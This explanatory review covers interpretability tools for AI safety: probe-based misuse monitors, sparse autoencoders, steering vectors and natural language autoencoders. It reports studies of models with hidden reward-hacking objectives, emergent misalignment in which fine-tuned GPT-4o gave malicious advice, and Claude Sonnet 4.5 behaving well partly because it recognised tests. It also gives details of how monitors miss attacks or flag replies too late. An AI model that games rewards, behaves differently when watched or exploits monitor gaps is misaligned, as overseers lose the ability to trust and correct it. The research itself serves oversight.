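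Keeping the probe's score helps because the two monitors tend to make different mistakes. If two monitors each missed 5% of attacks, together they would miss only 0.25% if their misses were independent, but still 5% if they always missed the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers.

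This is probably because the monitors use different evidence. Both external classifiers interpret the text themselves, while the probe uses the attacked model's own representation of it. An external classifier might misinterpret an encoded request, but Claude has to decode it to give a useful answer. But the experiment doesn't identify which signals the probe adds, and the researchers chose the best weights for these combinations on the same data they used to test them.

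#### Savings and actual use

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

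The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. Newer models, better software and the first cascade together account for a factor of 5.4, and replacing the small language model with a probe accounts for a further factor of about eight. Refusals were slightly less common in the cascade without a probe.

The evidence that probes made the system harder to break is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have found between one and two, so the difference could easily be due to chance. No attacker found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

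The traffic figures for the final system come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the monitor scored real conversations in parallel with the live service. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* describes such cascades as deployed at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's paper says the system guards Sonnet 4.5, but it reports only a trial on real traffic, which is weaker evidence of deployment than Google's statement about Gemini.

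### Running probes inside an inference engine

A probe requires little arithmetic but can still be hard to run. Companies serve models with inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which rearrange the computation to make it faster. Khatri (2026) built an open-source library that runs probes in vLLM, and describes in *Undercurrent* how this rearrangement affects them.

An inference engine processes many users' requests together. At one step, the first four rows of its activation table might be part of Alice's prompt and the fifth row Bob's next token. At the next step, Bob's token might come first, or Alice's request might have finished. The probe software has to work out whose request each row belongs to at every step. If it gets this wrong, it could stop Bob's conversation because of something Alice wrote.

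A probe may receive the wrong activations. To save time, vLLM delays one of the additions to the residual stream in Llama-type models until the next layer. A programmer who takes the first output of a layer gets the MLP's contribution instead of the full residual stream. The numbers have the right format, so the code doesn't crash, but the probe's scores are meaningless.

Stopping a harmful reply promptly is also difficult. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model writes at least one more token after the probe flags the reply. If the engine waits for the probe's result instead, every user in the batch waits too. Engines can also run faster by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it without the Python code in between, but this skips the code that captures the activations, so Khatri's library has to turn the feature off. Khatri tested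 the library with only one model worker, while the largest models need several.

*Undercurrent* reports speed only for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop processor. Eight small neural probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the model's time. Khatri makes no claim about graphics processors, where each token takes much less time and the same delay would matter more.

Alfano and colleagues measured Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, running on four NVIDIA B300 processors with 64 simultaneous users. They held back each token until the probe had scored it.

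| Where the probe ran | Loss of output speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| On one of the model's own processors | 4.8% | 4 processors |
| On a separate processor | 0.6% | 5 processors |

When the probe shared a processor with the model, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate processor nearly eliminated the slowdown but required a quarter more hardware, so output per processor fell by about 20%. A company could reduce the extra hardware by having one processor score activations for several copies of the model, if that processor had the capacity.

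#### Finding the harmful part of a session

Alfano and colleagues also see accuracy as an obstacle, particularly when a model works as an agent over a long session. A monitor's score should rise when a user makes a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help. Most earlier probes learned from one label per turn or per conversation, which gives little information about where the harm is.

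Reflection AI trained its probe on over a million labelled session segments. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small memory with each token, so its score can depend on what happened earlier. In a matched comparison, training on segment labels made the probe much better at locating harmful requests than training on session labels did (0.900 against 0.641, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm.

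When set to flag about 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight language model given the same segments as text, caught 72.7%. The gap almost disappeared for whole sessions, where the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The language models outperformed the probe on isolated requests at low false-alarm rates. Specialised training probably explains much of the probe's advantage, since nobody had trained Kimi K3 for this task.

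A probe can also raise an alert too late. In 28% of the harmful sessions, the first alert came after the first harmful segment. When the researchers replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers had never faced the probe, so they had no chance to adapt to it.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer has to train and calibrate a new one for each new model, while a text classifier can monitor any model. In October 2026 Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, described how it had connected its cyber monitors for Kimi K3 to an inference engine. According to Alfano and colleagues, who provide instructions for their own integration, Goodfire did not release its integration openly.

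### What interpretability added to an old technique

Probing predates most mechanistic interpretability research. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016 to learn what the layers of a neural network represent. Today's monitors use the same formula, which relies on standard statistics.

Interpretability research gave developers reason to expect that probes would work for safety. Khatri lists studies from 2022 onwards in which probes detected whether a model treated a statement as true, and whether it was about to behave deceptively. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* built a detector for the "sleeper agent" models from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" This one pair was enough to detect the backdoor, without any examples of insecure code.

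Misuse monitors learn from large collections of labelled examples, like any other classifier, and Reflection AI's probe was still improving after a million examples. Developers choose the layers and the probe design by testing which combination performs best, without needing to know what the probe's direction means or how the model computes it. Google DeepMind had AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 probe designs, and it arrived at designs similar to MultiMax by itself.

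Engineers could also have reached the same idea through ordinary machine learning, where reusing one network's internal representations for a new task is common. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared linear probes with retraining only the model's final layer. The probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size and added almost no computation. The retrained layer outperformed classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Both methods save money by reusing the model's internal representations, but only the probes come from interpretability.

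More elaborate interpretability tools might improve monitors. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did better than ordinary probes when computing was limited. Some newer monitors translate activations into text. The Gemini and Claude probes described here use neither technique.

The field's influence is clearer in who built the monitors and what they did next. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 transformer-circuits framework, is also an author of the Gemini paper, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The same companies have begun to use probes to detect misconduct by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating on its task. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026)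 lists activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for its internal agents, before a language model that reviews their work. Detecting a model's misconduct owes more to interpretability research than detecting misuse does, because a model that hides what it is doing may leave little evidence in its text.

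## Sparse autoencoders in auditing, detection and steering

A probe can detect only what its developers thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere began to use in 2023, don't need labels. An SAE is a second neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to, and an auditor who reads through the features might find something that nobody suspected.

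SAEs have helped researchers investigate strange model behaviour. In most direct comparisons on detecting or steering a known concept, they have performed worse than methods that take less compute.

### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

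Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *f*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its projections onto the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, so a component that sets negative values to zero outputs the correct strengths. If the first two features are each present at strength 2, the activation is about (1, 1.73) and the projections are 1, 1 and −2. The component then outputs the right features at half their strength. If all three are equally strong, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0).

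Superposition works only if few features are present at once. Most features are absent from any given text, and features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so the space can hold far more than 4,096 nearly separate features. If a model uses superposition, its features can't all line up with its neurons, and single neurons will be hard to interpret.

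### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximate activation *x̂*. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard equations, which in slightly simpler notation are

*z* = σ(*xE* + *b*)

*x̂* = *zD* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*. The list *z* is much longer than *x*, and the function σ sets weak values to zero. In Gemma Scope, a set of open SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, each feature has its own learned threshold. Each row of *D* is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

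Training minimises

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared length of the error. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the number of active features.

The two-dimensional example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the rows of *D* are the three directions above and *c* is zero. The strengths (2, 0, 0) reproduce the activation (2, 0) exactly. So do the strengths (3, 1, 1), because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first list and 0.3 for the second, so training favours the list that uses only one feature.

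Training produces features without descriptions of what they mean, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes such descriptions for Gemma Scope. To steer a model with a feature, researchers add a multiple of its row of *D* to the activations, or fix the feature's strength at a chosen value.

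### What the reconstruction loses

If an SAE captured everything in an activation, researchers could replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and the model would predict text equally well. In practice the predictions get worse, and a common measure makes the damage look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 if researchers delete the activations at one layer and to 2.24 if they substitute the reconstructions. The SAE is then said to recover 97% of the loss, because substitution avoids 7.76 of the 8 points that deletion adds.

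A reader of *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, asked how SAEs could recover more than 90% of the loss and still waste so much compute. Both can be true because large increases in training compute reduce a language model's loss only slightly. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a model with a loss of 2.24 was trained with a tenth of the compute of a model with a loss of 2.00. In 2024, OpenAI reported a compute gap of about this size for an SAE trained on GPT-4.

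A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAEs, like several other interpretability methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

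An imperfect description can still be useful, as work on outlier activations in quantization showed. An SAE is better judged by whether it helps someone do a task.

### The March 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a task in March 2025 by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective. They first trained it on text about supposed errors in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited errors that it had seen only in the text.

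Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included SAE features, prompts designed to draw out unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The game showed that a team with enough access could find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful, because all three successful teams could also search training documents that described the reward-model errors. An auditor of a commercial model may have no such documents, or far too many to search. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are otherwise sceptical of SAEs, but they cite the study as an example of what they see as the method's most promising use, exploring mysterious failures.

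### Tracing emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers reproduced it by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples per subject. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

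To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and calculated how much each feature's average strength had risen.
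3. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see which made the model misbehave.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, checked that subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better, and read the texts that activated them.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This may explain the spread. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning it on the kind of bad advice they would give strengthened the whole character.

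The toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models the researchers examined from the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, becoming clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. However, the researchers already knew from other misaligned models which feature to watch.

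Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment without using the SAE, and so did fine-tuning on correct health advice. The SAE mainly helped explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues say that it let them progress faster than simpler methods of analysing activations did, and that the work made them more optimistic about SAEs. They also call this a relatively easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing a model before and after a short round of training.

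### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a more negative conclusion in March 2025. Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including ones hidden in jailbreaks absent from the detector's training data. They chose this task because it mattered to people outside interpretability and SAEs might have an advantage on it.

The researchers expected an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data and fail on new jailbreaks. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to be more robust, because each feature was supposed to represent a meaningful concept. To make the task harder, they included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

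The linear probe scored an AUROC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples well. A probe with about 20 features fit them and worked on similar prompts, but was clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions lost information useful for classification. The team trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the reconstructions. The second probe's AUROC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts, but it was 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where the SAE was supposed to improve results. With an SAE trained further on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

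The SAEs did help to clean the data. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and other differences between the sets before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

### Probes on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. Because a single task could have been a poor choice for SAEs, the paper used 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball.

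The researchers also created four difficult conditions in which they thought SAEs might do better. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half the training examples, and tested probes on altered data such as translations. SAE probes did not improve average results in any of these conditions.

In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated an engineer who trains every available method, picks whichever does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve the final result. With plenty of data, the engineer would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and ended up with slightly worse results on average than without SAE probes.

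An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. That study used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the value at the last token. They tried the Anthropic approach and then gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement by letting them use attention to weight tokens.

| What the SAE probe reads | What the ordinary probes read | Tasks on which the SAE probe wins |
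|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Last token or attention-weighted text | 8.7% |

An SAE could thus look nine times better than before only because the ordinary probes had less information. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the researchers wanted SAEs to do better, but promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline.

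One of their examples shows how a feature's label can mislead. The task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature with a matching description scored 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

However, in the activation monitoring study mentioned in the previous section, SAE probes had an advantage when compute was limited.

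### Steering with SAE features

For steering, the best-known comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and tried to make the model work each concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

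score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model produce incoherent text about the concept.

The benchmark also measured how well each method detected the concepts.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
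| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest possible methods, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering, but asking the model to mention the concept worked better than any kind of steering.

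The two SAE rows suggest that the automatic feature descriptions were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the right feature, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. They note that the descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen responded by labelling the features differently. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users add tags such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. On tags from several forums, the relabelled features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline and far better than the original benchmark suggested, but prompting still worked best.

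Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, from an SAE with about 131,000 features, so their result doesn't mean that a typical feature steers well. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, perhaps because a tag is easier to understand than an automatic description. The researchers themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less suitable for products.

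### Known and unknown concepts

A popular way to reconcile these results is to say that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, but not for detecting or steering concepts that someone can already name. The second half of this claim fits the evidence well. Harmful intent, the 113 probing tasks and the AxBench concepts all came with labelled examples, or with names that a language model could use to write some. A linear probe can use those examples directly, whereas an SAE must have learned a suitable feature before the task was specified.

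There is less evidence for the first half. OpenAI's researchers knew about the misbehaviour, but not that a character would explain it. They also tried a more realistic search, comparing the models only on the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor reading the list would probably have noticed them, but would have needed further tests to learn that they caused the misbehaviour.

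*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts OpenAI's method to look for the training data responsible for the misalignment. It ranks the 200 features that rise most in each subject area, after removing changes that any training on that subject would cause. The researchers then choose among them by hand, favouring descriptions that mention jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or mockery. Because this choice depends on what they expect to find, it works for misbehaviour that people already recognise but might miss a completely new kind whose description looks innocent.

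The clearest discoveries made with sparse autoencoders are faults in datasets, which simpler methods can also find. In one dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature could distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Using another feature, they found grammatical errors in sentences that a standard dataset labelled as correct. When three language models voted on whether 1,000 of its sentences were grammatical, the result differed from the label for 25% of them.

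The researchers then used ordinary logistic regression to find both faults, by looking at the texts it scored highest. SAEs still have an advantage, because they split what a probe gives as a single mixed signal into several features that someone can check separately. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed their question-mark problem with linear probes alone.

An SAE can also miss an unexpected concept because it never learned a feature for that concept, and the list of features wouldn't show the gap. SAEs quickly give researchers hypotheses to test by other means, but if an SAE reveals no problems, that isn't good evidence that the model has none.

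### Who uses SAEs

Anthropic has used SAE features in safety audits of released Claude models, which puts them at the occasional level. Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research after its negative results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the change of strategy this was part of. Smith and colleagues keep SAEs as one of their tools.

Commercial use is harder to establish. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, mentions work with the Arc Institute's DNA models as a real-world application of interpretability. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and the Arc Institute itself would need to confirm that it relies on SAEs. Even that would show use in research, not in a running service.

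### The case for ordinary neurons

Researchers developed SAEs because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks he and others misread it. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, he argues that most neurons are understandable and that researchers can study them without an SAE.

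Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image model in which the field first studied circuits. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense at the time. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements designed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smaller versions should have packed unrelated concepts together.

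Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the string "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its functions were unrelated.

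Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more objective tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and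 colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, support the argument in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, helping the model to name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

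#### Replies to the neuron argument

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests the claim about sparsity in 23 open models. It measures how many neurons per token a model needs to keep the rise in its loss to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
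| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. An explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for a single token is hard to call simple, even if each neuron has a clear description. inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's model has a shared expert that processes every token, and that Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the share they kept from about 8% to 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them.

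In a shorter reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers most need explanations of unusual behaviour, so testingthewaters proposes harder tests, such as jailbreaks, gibberish, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

Readable neurons also wouldn't rule out superposition, because superposition is different from polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways a neuron can respond to unrelated features without superposition. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular and fit into two dimensions, but both neurons in the layer respond to both features. Superposition can also occur even if each neuron is readable. According to inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million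 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their outputs have to overlap there. An SAE trained on the residual stream might therefore still separate features that neurons leave mixed.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's neurons directly, without an SAE. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAEs looked most promising for finding such behaviours, but neurons are already part of the model, so engineers don't have to train a second network.

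## Steering vectors and activation-to-text translation in safety testing

Auditors often test a model by putting it in a tempting situation and watching what it does. This works poorly if the model recognises the test. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them, so they used steering vectors to suppress that recognition and ran the tests again. In 2026 they added a tool that translates activations into English, and they used both methods to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

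### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation that someone is testing it, whether or not the model says so. Anthropic's system card, as summarised in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), reports that Sonnet 4.5 faced 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into a misaligned action. It never took the action, but in more than 80 scenarios it said it suspected a test.

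A score of zero could mean that the model would behave well anywhere, or that it behaves well when it notices a test. To separate these possibilities, the researchers looked for directions that might carry the awareness. Some came from a pair of sentences that differ in one word:

*v* = *h*("The following is a fictional scenario") − *h*("The following is a real scenario")

Here *h* is the model's activation for each sentence. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever they have in common. For example, if they are (3, 2) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0). The researchers then steered the model away from *v* during the test. The model mentioned tests less often, and with some of the directions it began to misbehave.

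| Condition | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Steered away from awareness, most settings | 0–5% |
| Steered away from awareness, worst settings | 8–9% |
| The previous model | about 11% |

Steering can also damage a model, which might be enough to make it misbehave. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with random directions, which neither reduced the talk of tests nor brought back the misaligned actions. The worst results, 8–9%, are unlikely to be due to chance, because zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of at most about 3%. But they are the highest from several settings, so they probably overstate the typical effect.

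Anthropic interprets the results to mean that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and that the model was not scheming to pass. The modest rates are consistent with this interpretation but don't prove it, because a vector made from the words "fictional" and "real" may change more than the model's belief about being tested.

Steering a model to suppress its awareness of being tested is one of the simplest techniques in the field. It needs no sparse autoencoder and no account of how the model recognises a test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team nevertheless chose it as the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers could instead write more realistic scenarios, but that would change the test. Steering lets them compare the same prompts with and without the awareness. It does require access to the weights, so outside testers can't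 use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

To build a steering vector, researchers must already know which concept they want to change, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being told what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents the activation as a passage of text instead of a list of features.

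An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run text through the original model, whose weights stay fixed, and save an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale it to length one.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the software inserts *h* in place of the usual token vector. The verbalizer writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens.
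3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads *z* but never sees *h*. It has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into an estimate *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error, *L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with the description as its input and *h* as its target. The verbalizer chooses discrete words, and gradients can't pass through that choice, so it is trained by reinforcement learning with −*L* as its reward. If it writes two descriptions of the same activation and the reconstructor's errors are 0.2 and 0.6, training makes the first description more likely and the second less likely.

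Two unmodified copies of the model would not work, because neither has ever received a late-layer activation as input. The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. In early experiments without this preparation, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as reconstruction improved. During the main training, a penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable prose.

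Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / *V*

where *V* is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. If *V* is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Guessing the mean every time would score 0. Their NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, so a fifth or more of the variation never made it through the text.

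Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a system in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic.

### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or understandable to people.

The two copies could, for example, develop a private code in which word order or punctuation carries the information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. The verbalizer could also copy the text the original model was reading. It does quote some sentences, but the limit of about 500 tokens keeps it from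 repeating a long context in full.

False details are a bigger problem in practice. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA produced an explanation that wrongly said the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Such an error can still help the reconstructor. If the activation mainly represents "Korean dynastic history", naming any well-known chronicle of the period points to roughly the right region of activation space.

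When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one. This difference was clear only on average, so it can't be used to check a single claim. False claims remained common throughout training, and writing quality declined.

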